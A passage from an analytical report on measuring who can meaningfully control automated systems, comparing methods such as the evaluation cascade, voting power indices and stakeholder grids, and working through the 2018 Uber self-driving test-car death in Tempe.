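| Knowledge | Does the agent understand what the system does and what the change would do? | Predictions of how the system will behave, compared with what it then does |
| Time | Can the agent finish before the harm happens? | Dates from an earlier case, or a timed drill |
| Feedback | Does the agent find out that a change is needed, and whether it worked? | A report that the agent received, with the date |
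| Willingness | Would the agent act if acting were costly? | A past decision that cost the agent money or popularity |

An agent that lacks one requirement can't make up for it with more of another. The FAA had plenty of authority over the Boeing 737 MAX, but its certification engineers didn't know that MCAS had changed, and more authority would not have fixed that. The analyst should therefore look for the requirement each agent meets least well, which is also the most useful one to improve.

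One way to assess an agent's knowledge of the system comes from a focus group of five experts on meaningful human control, reported in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024). One expert proposed asking an operator what a robot would do in a particular situation, then having the robot perform the task and comparing its behaviour with the prediction. The expert warned that such a test is hard to generalise beyond specific situations. The test should also work for distal agents. For example, a regulator's staff could predict how a car will respond to a pedestrian in heavy rain, then watch a trial to see whether they were right.

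For time, the analyst can add up three delays:

time to notice + time to decide + time to deliver the change < time until the harm

Suppose that late braking is likely to kill someone within a year. A carmaker that needs two months to notice the problem, one to decide what to do and one to update the cars has enough time to prevent that death. A standards committee that takes five years is too slow, but it might prevent later deaths, so the analyst has to specify which harm the agent is supposed to prevent.

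Willingness belongs on the list because an analyst who ignores it will predict actions that never happen. But it should have its own column. If the analyst merged it with the other five, a carmaker could lower its assessed capacity, and perhaps its share of the blame, just by refusing to act. The remedies also differ, since an unwilling agent needs pressure or incentives, while one that is willing but unable to act needs resources or powers.

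### Responsibility charts

Many organisations already have a RACI chart, which seems to answer these questions. It lists tasks and gives each person or team a letter for each one. R (responsible) means doing the work, A (accountable) answering for the result, C (consulted) giving advice beforehand, and I (informed) hearing about it. The usual rule is one A per task.

The table compares a made-up chart for correcting the braking software with what an analyst might find by asking around.

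| Agent | Letter | What happens in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | R | Can write the correction in an afternoon, but needs three signatures to release it |
| Safety manager | A | Can refuse to sign, but sees only a one-page summary of the driving logs |
| Camera supplier | C | Hears about changes after the cars have them |
| Regulator | I | Can order a recall if it dislikes what it hears |

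The chart shows what people are supposed to do. Using it as evidence of what they can do overstates the capacity of the safety manager and the supplier, and understates the regulator's.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, combine a similar chart with interviews. Their matrix sets out the type and level of responsibility that leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities have at each stage of an AI system's life. An outside assessor then interviews each group about whether it carried out its responsibilities. The method also includes a rubric of good practice and a report template. Kim and colleagues tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and also interviewed six experts. They consider the results encouraging but early, and don't claim to have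 shown that a better process causes better outcomes.

Interviews can also reveal disagreements that a chart would not show. An analyst might ask everyone listed in the table who could stop tomorrow's software update, and how. If the engineer and the safety manager name each other, quite possibly nobody would stop it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats inconsistent answers to such questions as evidence that people have different understandings of who is responsible.

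### The moral crumple zone

When people's actual capacity to shape a system differs from their capacity on paper, the person nearest the machine often takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, along with the media coverage, and introduces the term "moral crumple zone" for that person's position. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. This can happen by accident or by design.

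In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) found this mismatch in three crashes of partially automated cars between 2016 and 2018. In one, a Tesla driver was killed on a rural highway in Florida when his car hit the side of a lorry's trailer. The car's sensors had not detected the trailer, and its emergency braking neither warned him nor braked. Investigators found that the system was working as designed. Tesla had told drivers to pay full attention at all times and be ready to act at once.

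The driver could in principle have prevented the crash, but Calvert and colleagues cite a large body of research showing that people whose only task is to monitor a car lose awareness of what is happening and react slowly. They conclude that drivers can't reasonably be expected to perform the role that manufacturers, and even the law, give them. A driver may well understand that he will be blamed for failing in this role and still be unable to perform it.

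*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) proposes measuring how much a person contributes to the outcome, since nobody can have meaningful control over a system without helping to cause its results. If an operator approves every recommendation a machine makes, anyone who knows the recommendations can predict all the outcomes without knowing anything about her, so she contributes almost nothing even though she signs off on every decision. The same check is useful for a certifier who has never refused a certificate. The applicants may all have been excellent, so the analyst should ask what would have led to a refusal.

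Once an organisation finds such a mismatch, it can either move the responsibility to whoever already has the controls or give the responsible person those controls. Rewriting the driver's manual in stronger language leaves both the responsibility and the controls where they were.

### The problem of many hands

The opposite mistake is to divide responsibility among so many agents that none of them is held responsible. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was describing governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result.

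Suppose six teams work on the late-braking car and each adds a twentieth of a second to its reaction time. At 50 kilometres an hour the car travels about 70 centimetres in that time, which seems harmless. Together the six delays add more than four metres to the stopping distance. Each team can truthfully say that its own delay alone would probably not have killed anyone, and no team could have removed the whole delay.

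Examining the teams one at a time would make all six look unimportant, so the analyst also needs to ask who can see and limit the car's total reaction time. If nobody can, the carmaker should create that role, perhaps by putting one engineer in charge of the total and letting her reject any team's contribution.

A RACI chart names only one accountable person (the "A") for each task, partly to avoid the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that no one can be held responsible for it. But if the accountable person can't see the combined work or reject any part of it, they become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a result they had little control over.

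### The evaluation cascade

*A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) divides automated driving into vehicle and driver components so that an analyst can follow the chain of control through them. The evaluation cascade, also from 2019, quantifies this chain to measure how well a system meets the tracing condition.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues have an evaluator score each agent on four aspects, using a six-point scale. They report results out of 5, so the scale runs from 0 to 5.

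- A: how far the agent exerts operational control
- B: how far a human agent is involved
- C: how well the agent can understand and use the system
- D: how well the agent understands their moral responsibility for the system

The evaluator works through the aspects in order, starting with A. For each aspect, the evaluator takes the highest score that any human agent achieves, compares it with the result from the previous aspect, if there is one, and keeps the lower of the two. These results are called critical scores, and the critical score for D is the system's final score.

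In symbols, if *m* is the highest human score for an aspect:

final score = min(*m*A, *m*B, *m*C, *m*D)

The order of the aspects therefore makes no difference to the final score, though it does affect the critical scores along the way.

The published example is a car that either a person or the automation can drive. It scores 5 for operational control and 4 for involvement, but only 2 for each of the other aspects, so the final score is 2 out of 5. On this reading, the car's weakness is that nobody understands well enough how it behaves in practice. It's harder to tell how serious the moral responsibility problem is. If the second 2 is a critical score, the agents' best score for D could be anything from 2 to 5, because the 2 for understanding would carry forward.

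The experts in Verhagen and colleagues' focus group had a similar concern. Most found the cascade valuable, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. But they all wanted to see the separate critical scores, since combining them discards information about what to fix. They also rejected a pass mark. Because the scores are subjective, they thought designers should aim for the highest score they can reach, and one said that a human should still judge whether the system meets the tracing condition. Four of the five had published on how to put meaningful human control into practice, so they were well informed but hardly neutral about measuring it.

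### A system that scores well without a capable agent

The cascade has a deeper problem that appears only when agents have different strengths. In a hypothetical example, a car has three agents. The driver can steer and brake but barely understands the automation. The designer understands it completely but thinks road safety is mostly someone else's job. The regulator takes its responsibility very seriously but has only a rough idea of how the car works.

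| | A | B | C | D | Weakest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Designer | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Regulator | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Highest score | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | |
| Critical score | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | |

The car's high score of 4 out of 5 combines the driver's physical control, the designer's knowledge and the regulator's moral concern. No single agent has all three, and each has a serious weakness, with a lowest score of 1 or less.

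This is not a quirk of the numbers. Pick any agent and any aspect. The agent's weakest score can't be higher than their score for that aspect, which in turn can't be higher than the best score anyone has for it. So every agent's weakest score is at or below the best score for every aspect, and it follows that:

the largest of the agents' weakest scores ≤ the smallest of the best scores

The left side measures the most capable single agent, and the right side is the cascade's final score. The cascade can never be the stricter measure, and the gap between them can be large, as it is here.

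Santoni de Sio and colleagues take the highest score because, they argue, control may already be guaranteed if one agent performs an aspect perfectly. That is reasonable within a single aspect, since a car doesn't need two people who understand it perfectly. But it doesn't justify combining one person's understanding with another's sense of responsibility. The tracing condition, as they state it, requires at least one agent to have both sufficient technical expertise and moral awareness. In the example, the designer has the expertise and the regulator has the moral awareness, so the car could score 4 on a test of the condition and still fail to meet it.

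Taking the highest score also ignores back-ups. A second designer who scored 5 for understanding would not change the car's score, even though losing its only designer would lower that score from 4 to 2. Calvert includes redundancy among his principles and thinks it can increase meaningful human control. An analyst using the cascade can check for redundancy by removing one agent at a time and recalculating the score. If the score drops sharply, the system depends on an agent whom no one else could replace.

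### When to combine people's abilities

Pooling abilities is sometimes justified. A recall committee might include an engineer who knows what the fault is, a lawyer who knows what the company must report and a director who can spend the money. None of them could manage a recall alone, but they can meet, share what they know and announce the recall the next day.

The committee's members can combine their abilities because they communicate before they have to act. The designer's knowledge doesn't help the driver in the same way. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the driver has only a second or two to react and can't consult the designer.

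An analyst can use the control structure to tell these cases apart. Two agents' scores can be pooled if an arrow runs from the one who knows to the one who can act, and if information travels along it quickly enough. Boeing's engineers and the FAA staff who approved pilot training for the 737 MAX need separate scores because the news about MCAS did not reach the FAA staff along any such arrow.

One agent can sometimes give another an ability in advance. The designer might teach drivers what the automation can't do, or build a clear warning into the car. If this works, the driver's own score for understanding should rise, and there should be less need for pooling. If the score is still 1 after training, the training probably failed.

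Moral responsibility is harder to pool. A regulator with a strong sense of duty can force a careless designer to fix a known fault, but can't easily make the designer look for unknown ones. It seems best to pool moral responsibility only when the conscientious agent can check the other's work.

### Replacing operational control

Aspect A, operational control, causes a separate problem when assessing distal agents. It means acting directly on the system while it runs, which distal agents by definition don't do. The designer's 1 and the regulator's 0 in column A therefore show only that they are distal. Because the lowest score decides the result, neither agent could score above 1 overall, even with perfect scores on every other aspect.

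Leaving out A changes the order. The designer and the regulator now each have a lowest score of 2, while the driver, the only person in the car, still has a lowest score of 1.

The cascade's rules count only human agents, but in its own example the car's driving system receives the scores for the first two aspects. Some exception of this kind is hard to avoid. If only humans counted, a car that nobody could steer would score 0 for operational control, and that 0 would carry through to the end of the cascade however well the designers understood the car. This would contradict the theory that the cascade is meant to make measurable, since Santoni de Sio and colleagues hold that people can have meaningful human control without any operational control.

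Dropping A altogether isn't a good solution either, because it would raise the cascade's score for the invented car from 4 to 5 and leave no measure of whether anyone can act. A better option is to replace A, for distal agents only, with the ability to make an explicit distal update. The scale below is the author's own proposal, and nobody has tested it.

| Score | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
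| 0 | Nothing that would lead to an update |
| 1 | Ask someone else for an update |
| 2 | Provide evidence that someone with authority has to consider |
| 3 | Order or make an update, if others cooperate |
| 4 | Make an update alone, but too slowly for some of the harms that matter |
| 5 | Make an update alone and in time |

Suppose the designer scores 4 on this scale, because she can send new software to every car within a few weeks. The regulator scores 3, because it can order a recall but relies on the carmaker to carry it out. The lowest score for each is still 2, but neither low score now results from being far from the car. The designer is weakest in involvement after release and sense of responsibility. Her managers could address this by sending her the crash reports and making road safety part of her job. The regulator needs more involvement and a better understanding of the car,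 so it might hire someone who can read driving logs. With A in the table, an analyst could have concluded that the most urgent problem was the regulator's inability to steer.

Drivers should still be assessed on the original aspect A. They can rarely do more than ask for an update, so assessing them on the replacement would give them unfairly low ratings, just as assessing regulators on operational control does.

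### Power over formal approvals

Some agents influence a system by voting yes or no, and their power can be measured more exactly with an index that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954. If the voters say yes one at a time, the pivotal voter is the one whose yes first gives the proposal enough support. A voter's index is the fraction of all possible voting orders in which they are pivotal.

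Suppose a developer can release an autonomous system only if it decides to do so itself and at least one of two regulators approves. Three agents can line up in six orders:

| Order | Pivotal agent |
|---|---|
| Developer, Regulator 1, Regulator 2 | Regulator 1 |
| Developer, Regulator 2, Regulator 1 | Regulator 2 |
| Regulator 1, Developer, Regulator 2 | Developer |
| Regulator 2, Developer, Regulator 1 | Developer |
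| Regulator 1, Regulator 2, Developer | Developer |
| Regulator 2, Regulator 1, Developer | Developer |

The developer is pivotal in four of the six orders, so its index is 2/3. Each regulator's index is 1/6. The developer has more power because nobody can replace it, while either regulator can replace the other.

The index is most useful for comparing rules. If the developer needs approval from a single regulator, each has an index of 1/2. If a second regulator is added and approval from either is enough, the regulators' combined share falls to 1/3. If the developer needs both approvals, each of the three agents has 1/3, so the regulators' combined formal power doubles to 2/3 without any new staff or expertise. If the developer needs approval from only one of *n* regulators, its index is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is over 90% with ten regulators.

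An agent's power to release a system can differ from its power to stop it. If the developer and the two regulators could each withdraw the system from use without the others' agreement, each would have 1/3 of the power to stop it. The analyst should therefore calculate the index separately for each decision.

The index measures only part of the first of the six requirements for capacity. The calculation treats every order as equally likely and allows only yes or no, although an approval can come with conditions. It takes no account of information, so the FAA would have had the same index if it had understood MCAS. It also ignores informal pressure. The journalists who reported on Tesla's video games had no vote and would have scored 0, and a regulator whose staff hope to work for the developer scores the same as an independent one.

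### Power-interest grids

Managers who need a quick overview often use a power-interest grid, which most textbooks credit to Aubrey Mendelow. It sorts stakeholders by how much power they have over a project and how much interest they take in it. The late-braking car might produce the following grid:

| | Low interest | High interest |
|---|---|---|
| **High power** | Legislature, busy with other matters | Carmaker's safety managers, regulator |
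| **Low power** | Shareholder with ten shares | Families of people the car has hit |

The standard advice is to work closely with stakeholders who have both high power over the system and high interest in it, keep those with high power but low interest satisfied, keep those with low power but high interest informed, and spend little effort on the rest.

The grid takes minutes to draw and includes willingness, which the cascade and the voting index omit. It's especially good at showing who has unused power. For example, if the legislature could require reports of near misses but has never thought about it, getting its attention might achieve more than another meeting with the regulator.

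However, "power" combines authority, means, knowledge and time, so a regulator with strong legal powers and no engineers goes in the same box as one that has both. "Interest" is also ambiguous, because a carmaker that wants to fix the fault and one that wants to conceal it are both highly interested. Writing "for" or "against" next to each name helps distinguish them.

A bigger worry is that the grid's advice reflects the view of a manager who wants a project to go smoothly. It may be sensible for the carmaker to keep the legislature satisfied, but someone trying to make the car safer might prefer the legislature to be dissatisfied. An analyst also should not ignore the families just because they are low on the power axis. The grid needs frequent revision, as does the ranking by power, legitimacy and urgency.

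### Network measures

An analyst can also treat a map of influence as a network and calculate how central each agent is. The simplest measure, degree, is the number of arrows attached to an agent. Betweenness, which the sociologist Linton Freeman defined in 1977, is how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. If several paths are equally short, each counts as a fraction.

In the case of Tesla's video games, influence ran from the press to the regulator to Tesla to the cars. The regulator has a betweenness of 2 because it lies on the shortest paths from the press to Tesla and from the press to the cars. Tesla also scores 2, because it lies on the paths from the press and the regulator to the cars. The press scores 0 because it lies on no path between two others, even though it started the chain.

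Betweenness is useful for finding bottlenecks. An agent with a high score may be able to block or distort what passes through it, so the analyst should ask what would happen if that agent were slow or badly informed. An agent can also score high without being able to change the system, as a clerk who forwards every crash report might.

The results can also depend heavily on a single arrow. Tesla's managers presumably read newspapers, so an analyst could reasonably draw an arrow from the press straight to Tesla. The shortest path from the press to the cars would then bypass the regulator, whose betweenness would drop from 2 to 0. Yet nothing about the regulator has changed, and its investigation still came before the update. This is a serious weakness because analysts agree least about links, as the tests of AcciMap showed.

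Network measures are therefore worth calculating only for large maps, where nobody can spot the bottlenecks by eye. For a map with ten agents, looking at the drawing is probably just as good. An analyst who does calculate them should add and remove the doubtful arrows to see whether the ranking changes.

### When to write a judgement instead

Scores work best for comparisons in which little else changes. A team could reasonably use the cascade to compare two versions of the same car, if the same people score both and keep all the separate results. One expert in the firefighting study thought the scores could show which of two robots would be easier to correct. Scores can also help a team pick out which agents on a list of fifty need a closer look.

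These scores support only limited arithmetic. A 4 for understanding is better than a 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as good, so averages mean little. Taking the highest and lowest scores is safer because it depends only on their order. But even this assumes that a 3 for understanding is as good as a 3 for moral responsibility, and it's hard to see how anyone could check that.

Behaviour alone also doesn't show how far an agent can shape the system. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, found in driving-simulator experiments that behavioural data could capture some aspects of tracking, but that tracing can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Two drivers may both keep their hands on the wheel when only one realises she is responsible for what the car does. Distal agents are even harder to observe,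 because much of their work consists of meetings and documents. A regulator that has never ordered a recall may be powerless, uninformed or satisfied with the cars.

Interviews can provide what the behavioural data lacks. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) assessed tracking and tracing from 103 interviews, averaging 78 minutes each, with users of Tesla's driving automation. They found that tracing varied with how consistently drivers followed the safety rules, how confident they were and which mode they were using. A single score for "the driver" would have hidden this variation. The sample wasn't typical, because the researchers recruited mainly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, and Tesla had selected some of the users partly for their safety scores. The interviewers also asked only about driving, so assessing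 suppliers or regulators this way would require different questions.

A written judgement is the better choice when there are few agents, when the evidence is mixed or when somebody will lose money or reputation because of the result. It should cover the six requirements, identify the weakest and mention what would change the analyst's mind. For the regulator of the late-braking car, it might read:

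The regulator can order a recall and has done so twice in five years, once against strong opposition from a carmaker. It hears about deaths within a week but not about near misses. Nobody on its staff can read driving logs, so it would probably have to accept the carmaker's explanation of a crash. Hiring one analyst would help more than new legal powers. This assessment relies on published recall records and one interview with the head of enforcement, and the technical staff may disagree.

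Such a paragraph takes longer to write than a row of numbers, and a persuasive writer can make weak evidence sound strong. But the head of enforcement can read it and object that the agency hired a log analyst in March. If the assessment were only a score of 2 out of 5, she could argue for a 3 but couldn't tell which facts it had missed.

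## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle death as a worked example

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, called it the first recorded death involving a self-driving vehicle. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had added its own sensors and driving software. An ATG employee, the safety operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

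The crash is a good case for trying out the whole procedure because the evidence is unusually detailed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it doesn't assign blame or make rules. It published a final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and a docket of supporting evidence. The loss and the hazard are the same as for the late-braking car.

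### The last six seconds

The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at 44 miles an hour, just under the speed limit. Herzberg was walking from the central median towards the right, at a place with no crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lights. The NTSB reconstructed what the software recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
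| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

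The sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software was not designed to assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

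At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds she had walked too far for that to work, and only emergency braking was left. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, part of the docket, explains why the car didn't brake. ATG defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for braking force that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency the software waited one second before acting, a delay ATG called action suppression. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, though no alert told the operator that it had begun. ATG added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

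After that second, the software was designed to brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Braking hard could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The delay looks like the obvious fault, but the limit on how fast braking could build up probably mattered more. Suppose the software had begun braking at once, 1.2 seconds before impact, within its own limits. The speed it could have lost is roughly:

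½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second

That is about 8 miles an hour. The car was then going 43, so it would still have hit her at about 35. ATG later raised the build-up limit to 20, which would have cut the car's speed by about 16 miles an hour in the same time. These are the author's rough estimates, and they leave out the slowing that had already begun for a turn ahead. Predicting her path earlier would have helped far more than either change, since four seconds is enough for ordinary braking.

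### What the operator was doing

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had a phone near the bottom of the centre console. Records from the streaming service show that her account was playing a television show during the whole trip. The NTSB found that she was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

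Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction at the time. The car's video makes the road look darker than it was. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The operator knew that ATG banned phone use at the wheel, and her three weeks of training had covered jaywalking pedestrians. But she had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people watch a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and considers her long distraction a typical effect of it.

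### Mapping outward

The narrow boundary includes the car, its software and Vasquez. Herzberg goes on the separate list of affected people. Velodyne, which made the car's laser sensor, also stays off the map because the sensor detected Herzberg and the investigation didn't identify anything the company could have done differently.

#### The engineers

ATG's engineers decided how the software would classify objects, predict their paths and brake. The NTSB doesn't name them or explain who approved their decisions, so the map has to show them as a single box that a fuller study would split. For example, the people who wrote the path-prediction code may never have discussed jaywalkers with those who trained the operators.

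#### The managers

Until the autumn of 2017, ATG put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. ATG then simplified recording with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator now had more to do and no colleague to notice if she stopped watching the road.

A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. The Tempe site had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched a recording of Vasquez before the crash. ATG had no operational safety division, although according to NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* it did have a technical team for system safety. It also had no dedicated safety manager; the head of operations, who had no background in safety management, did that job as well.

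#### Volvo

The XC90 came with Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever ATG's software was driving. Volvo had given ATG the access it needed to disable them, and both companies thought the Volvo and ATG systems were incompatible. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

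Volvo's emergency braking was therefore missing for a technical reason, and no law required it. ATG's software did not fully replace it, because the software would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car also no longer had a second operator. Each of these decisions made the car depend more on one person watching the road, and nobody at ATG had the full-time job of assessing their combined effect.

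#### Arizona and the federal regulator

In 2015 Arizona's governor ordered state agencies to support the testing of self-driving vehicles. The order didn't require companies to apply for permission. It created an oversight committee to advise on how best to advance testing. A second order, signed 17 days before the crash, required companies to submit a written statement if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber's self-driving unit, ATG, always had an operator in the car, so it didn't submit one.

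The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles, but at the time it had none for automated driving. It had published guidance on 12 areas of safety and invited developers to submit voluntary reports on how they addressed each area. NHTSA neither approved nor publicly evaluated these reports. ATG submitted its first in November 2018, almost eight months after Herzberg died.

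#### The city

The list also includes the city of Tempe, which few people would think to add. The median next to the crash site had an X-shaped brick pattern that looked like a footpath, along with signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk 380 feet away. The NTSB couldn't determine how Herzberg had reached the median, so nobody knows whether the bricks influenced her. The city still passes the inclusion test because it could change the layout, and it did so after the crash.

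### The completed table

| Agent | Phase | Channel | Feasible act | What the agent knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATG's engineers | Design | Specification, updates | Keep an object's track when its classification changes, and allow for jaywalkers | False alarms were a risk, and ATG was training operators to expect jaywalkers | Left jaywalking out of the predictions and delayed emergency braking |
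| ATG's managers, on staffing | Testing | Staffing | Keep two people in each car | The tablet made recording easier | Cut the crew to one and ran more cars |
| ATG's managers, on supervision | Testing | Supervision, training | Review the camera footage regularly | Some operators were using phones at the wheel | Checked rarely, usually after a complaint |
| Volvo | Design | Parts | Help ATG to keep emergency braking on | The two systems could interfere with each other | Enabled ATG to switch it off |
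| Arizona | Before and during testing | Permission to test | Require a safety plan and have experts review it | Little about ATG's methods, since it asked for no application | Allowed the tests, then suspended them eight days after the crash |
| NHTSA | Before testing | Federal guidance | Make safety reports compulsory and evaluate them | Nothing from an ATG safety report, since there was none | Invited voluntary reports |
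| City of Tempe | Operation | Road layout | Remove the brick pattern | No pedestrian deaths or injuries there in ten years | Put up signs, then replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash |

The "knew" column is the hardest to fill in. Investigators could establish what ATG knew as a company, but that isn't the same as what a particular engineer or manager knew when making a decision.

### How much each agent could have done

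A judgement about capacity relies on hindsight if an analyst could not have made it the day before the crash. Most judgements about this case mix evidence from before the crash with evidence from after it, and the two are worth separating.

ATG's managers had the greatest capacity to act. They had the authority, the cars already had cameras, and ATG had used two-person crews until a few months earlier. The managers also had a warning, because ATG caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The policy called for dismissal, but ATG dismissed only nine and retrained the others. An industry guideline from 2015 already covered the training and oversight of test operators. Given what was known at the time, the managers should have supervised operators more closely.

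The claim that closer supervision would have caught Vasquez relies partly on hindsight. Nobody had reported her, and she had earned a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. A second operator would probably have discouraged her from watching a show, but might have become complacent too.

The engineers also had a lot of capacity, and their decision to leave out jaywalkers is hard to defend. ATG's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. ATG later ran the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that this version would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent.

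The braking delay is easier to understand. ATG's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. None of the 37 involved hitting a pedestrian. This record may have made sudden braking seem more dangerous than late braking, although the NTSB doesn't draw that connection. After the crash, ATG removed the delay and said that false alarms didn't increase, but by then its cars were driving at no more than 25 miles an hour, so this doesn't show that the engineers could have removed it safely at 45.

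Volvo's capacity was moderate. It knew its own brakes better than anyone and could have refused to let ATG disable them, but it needed ATG's help to make the two systems work together. The companies solved that problem within nine months of the crash by changing the frequency of ATG's radars and deciding which system had priority in each situation, so they could probably have solved it earlier. Anyone could have foreseen that switching off a working safety system would remove a layer of protection.

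The only evidence of how much difference Volvo's system would have made comes from later tests. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

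Arizona had ample authority to regulate ATG's tests. The 2015 order allowed its transportation director to add rules, and the governor's suspension of the tests shows how quickly the state could act. The state lacked information about how ATG was testing, mainly because it had chosen not to ask. California had required permits for such tests since 2014, so Arizona could have known before the crash that this was possible. It is much less certain that a permit would have saved Herzberg. The NTSB acknowledges that no comprehensive study has measured whether state rules make testing safer, and an official reading ATG's plan might have been satisfied by its phone ban and its cameras.

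NHTSA had authority over vehicles nationwide and had said in 2016 that it might one day make the reports compulsory. But a new federal requirement takes time to introduce, and without an agreed way to measure an automated car's perception, the agency would have struggled to judge the reports it received. It could have influenced testing across the whole industry, but it had less chance than Arizona of stopping this test.

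The case against the city rests almost entirely on hindsight. The city had put up signs, and ten years of crash records did not show that this stretch was dangerous for pedestrians. It could have changed the median cheaply, but it had no reason to think it should.

### How the map compares with the official findings

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three failings by ATG as contributing factors: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other two contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department.

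The map includes most of the same parties as the official list of causes but weights them differently. A probable cause tends to be the failure closest to the crash, whereas the map is meant to identify who could have prevented it. It puts ATG's managers first because they could have corrected the inattention of every operator in the fleet. It also separates the engineers from the managers, while the official list combines them under the company's safety culture. Volvo, NHTSA and the city are not among the official causes.

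The NTSB's recommendations match the stakeholder map more closely. Of the six, two went to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to ATG and one to an association of state motor vehicle administrators, and none concerned Vasquez. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and criticised NHTSA for failing to lead.

#### The legal outcome

The criminal case dealt with far fewer people. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019). The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the decision about charges to Sheila Polk, the attorney of another Arizona county (Polk, 2019). Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). She reached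 this decision in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez in 2020 with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). ABC15 reported that the conviction would become a misdemeanour under the plea agreement if she completed her probation.

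Vasquez fits the description of a moral crumple zone only in part. Unlike the driver of a car whose controls fail, she could probably have prevented the death by doing what ATG had trained her to do. She also broke a rule that she knew. But ATG gave her a job that people are known to do badly, assigned one person to it instead of two, and hardly checked on her. A criminal court can decide whether she committed a crime, but its verdict is little evidence of how much influence the others had.

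### What changed afterwards

ATG stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its permission. It closed the Tempe site in May 2018. When it started again that December, it used a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh, and almost every safeguard that had been missing in Tempe was in place:

- Two people rode in each car, and the person in the driver's seat worked at most four hours a shift.
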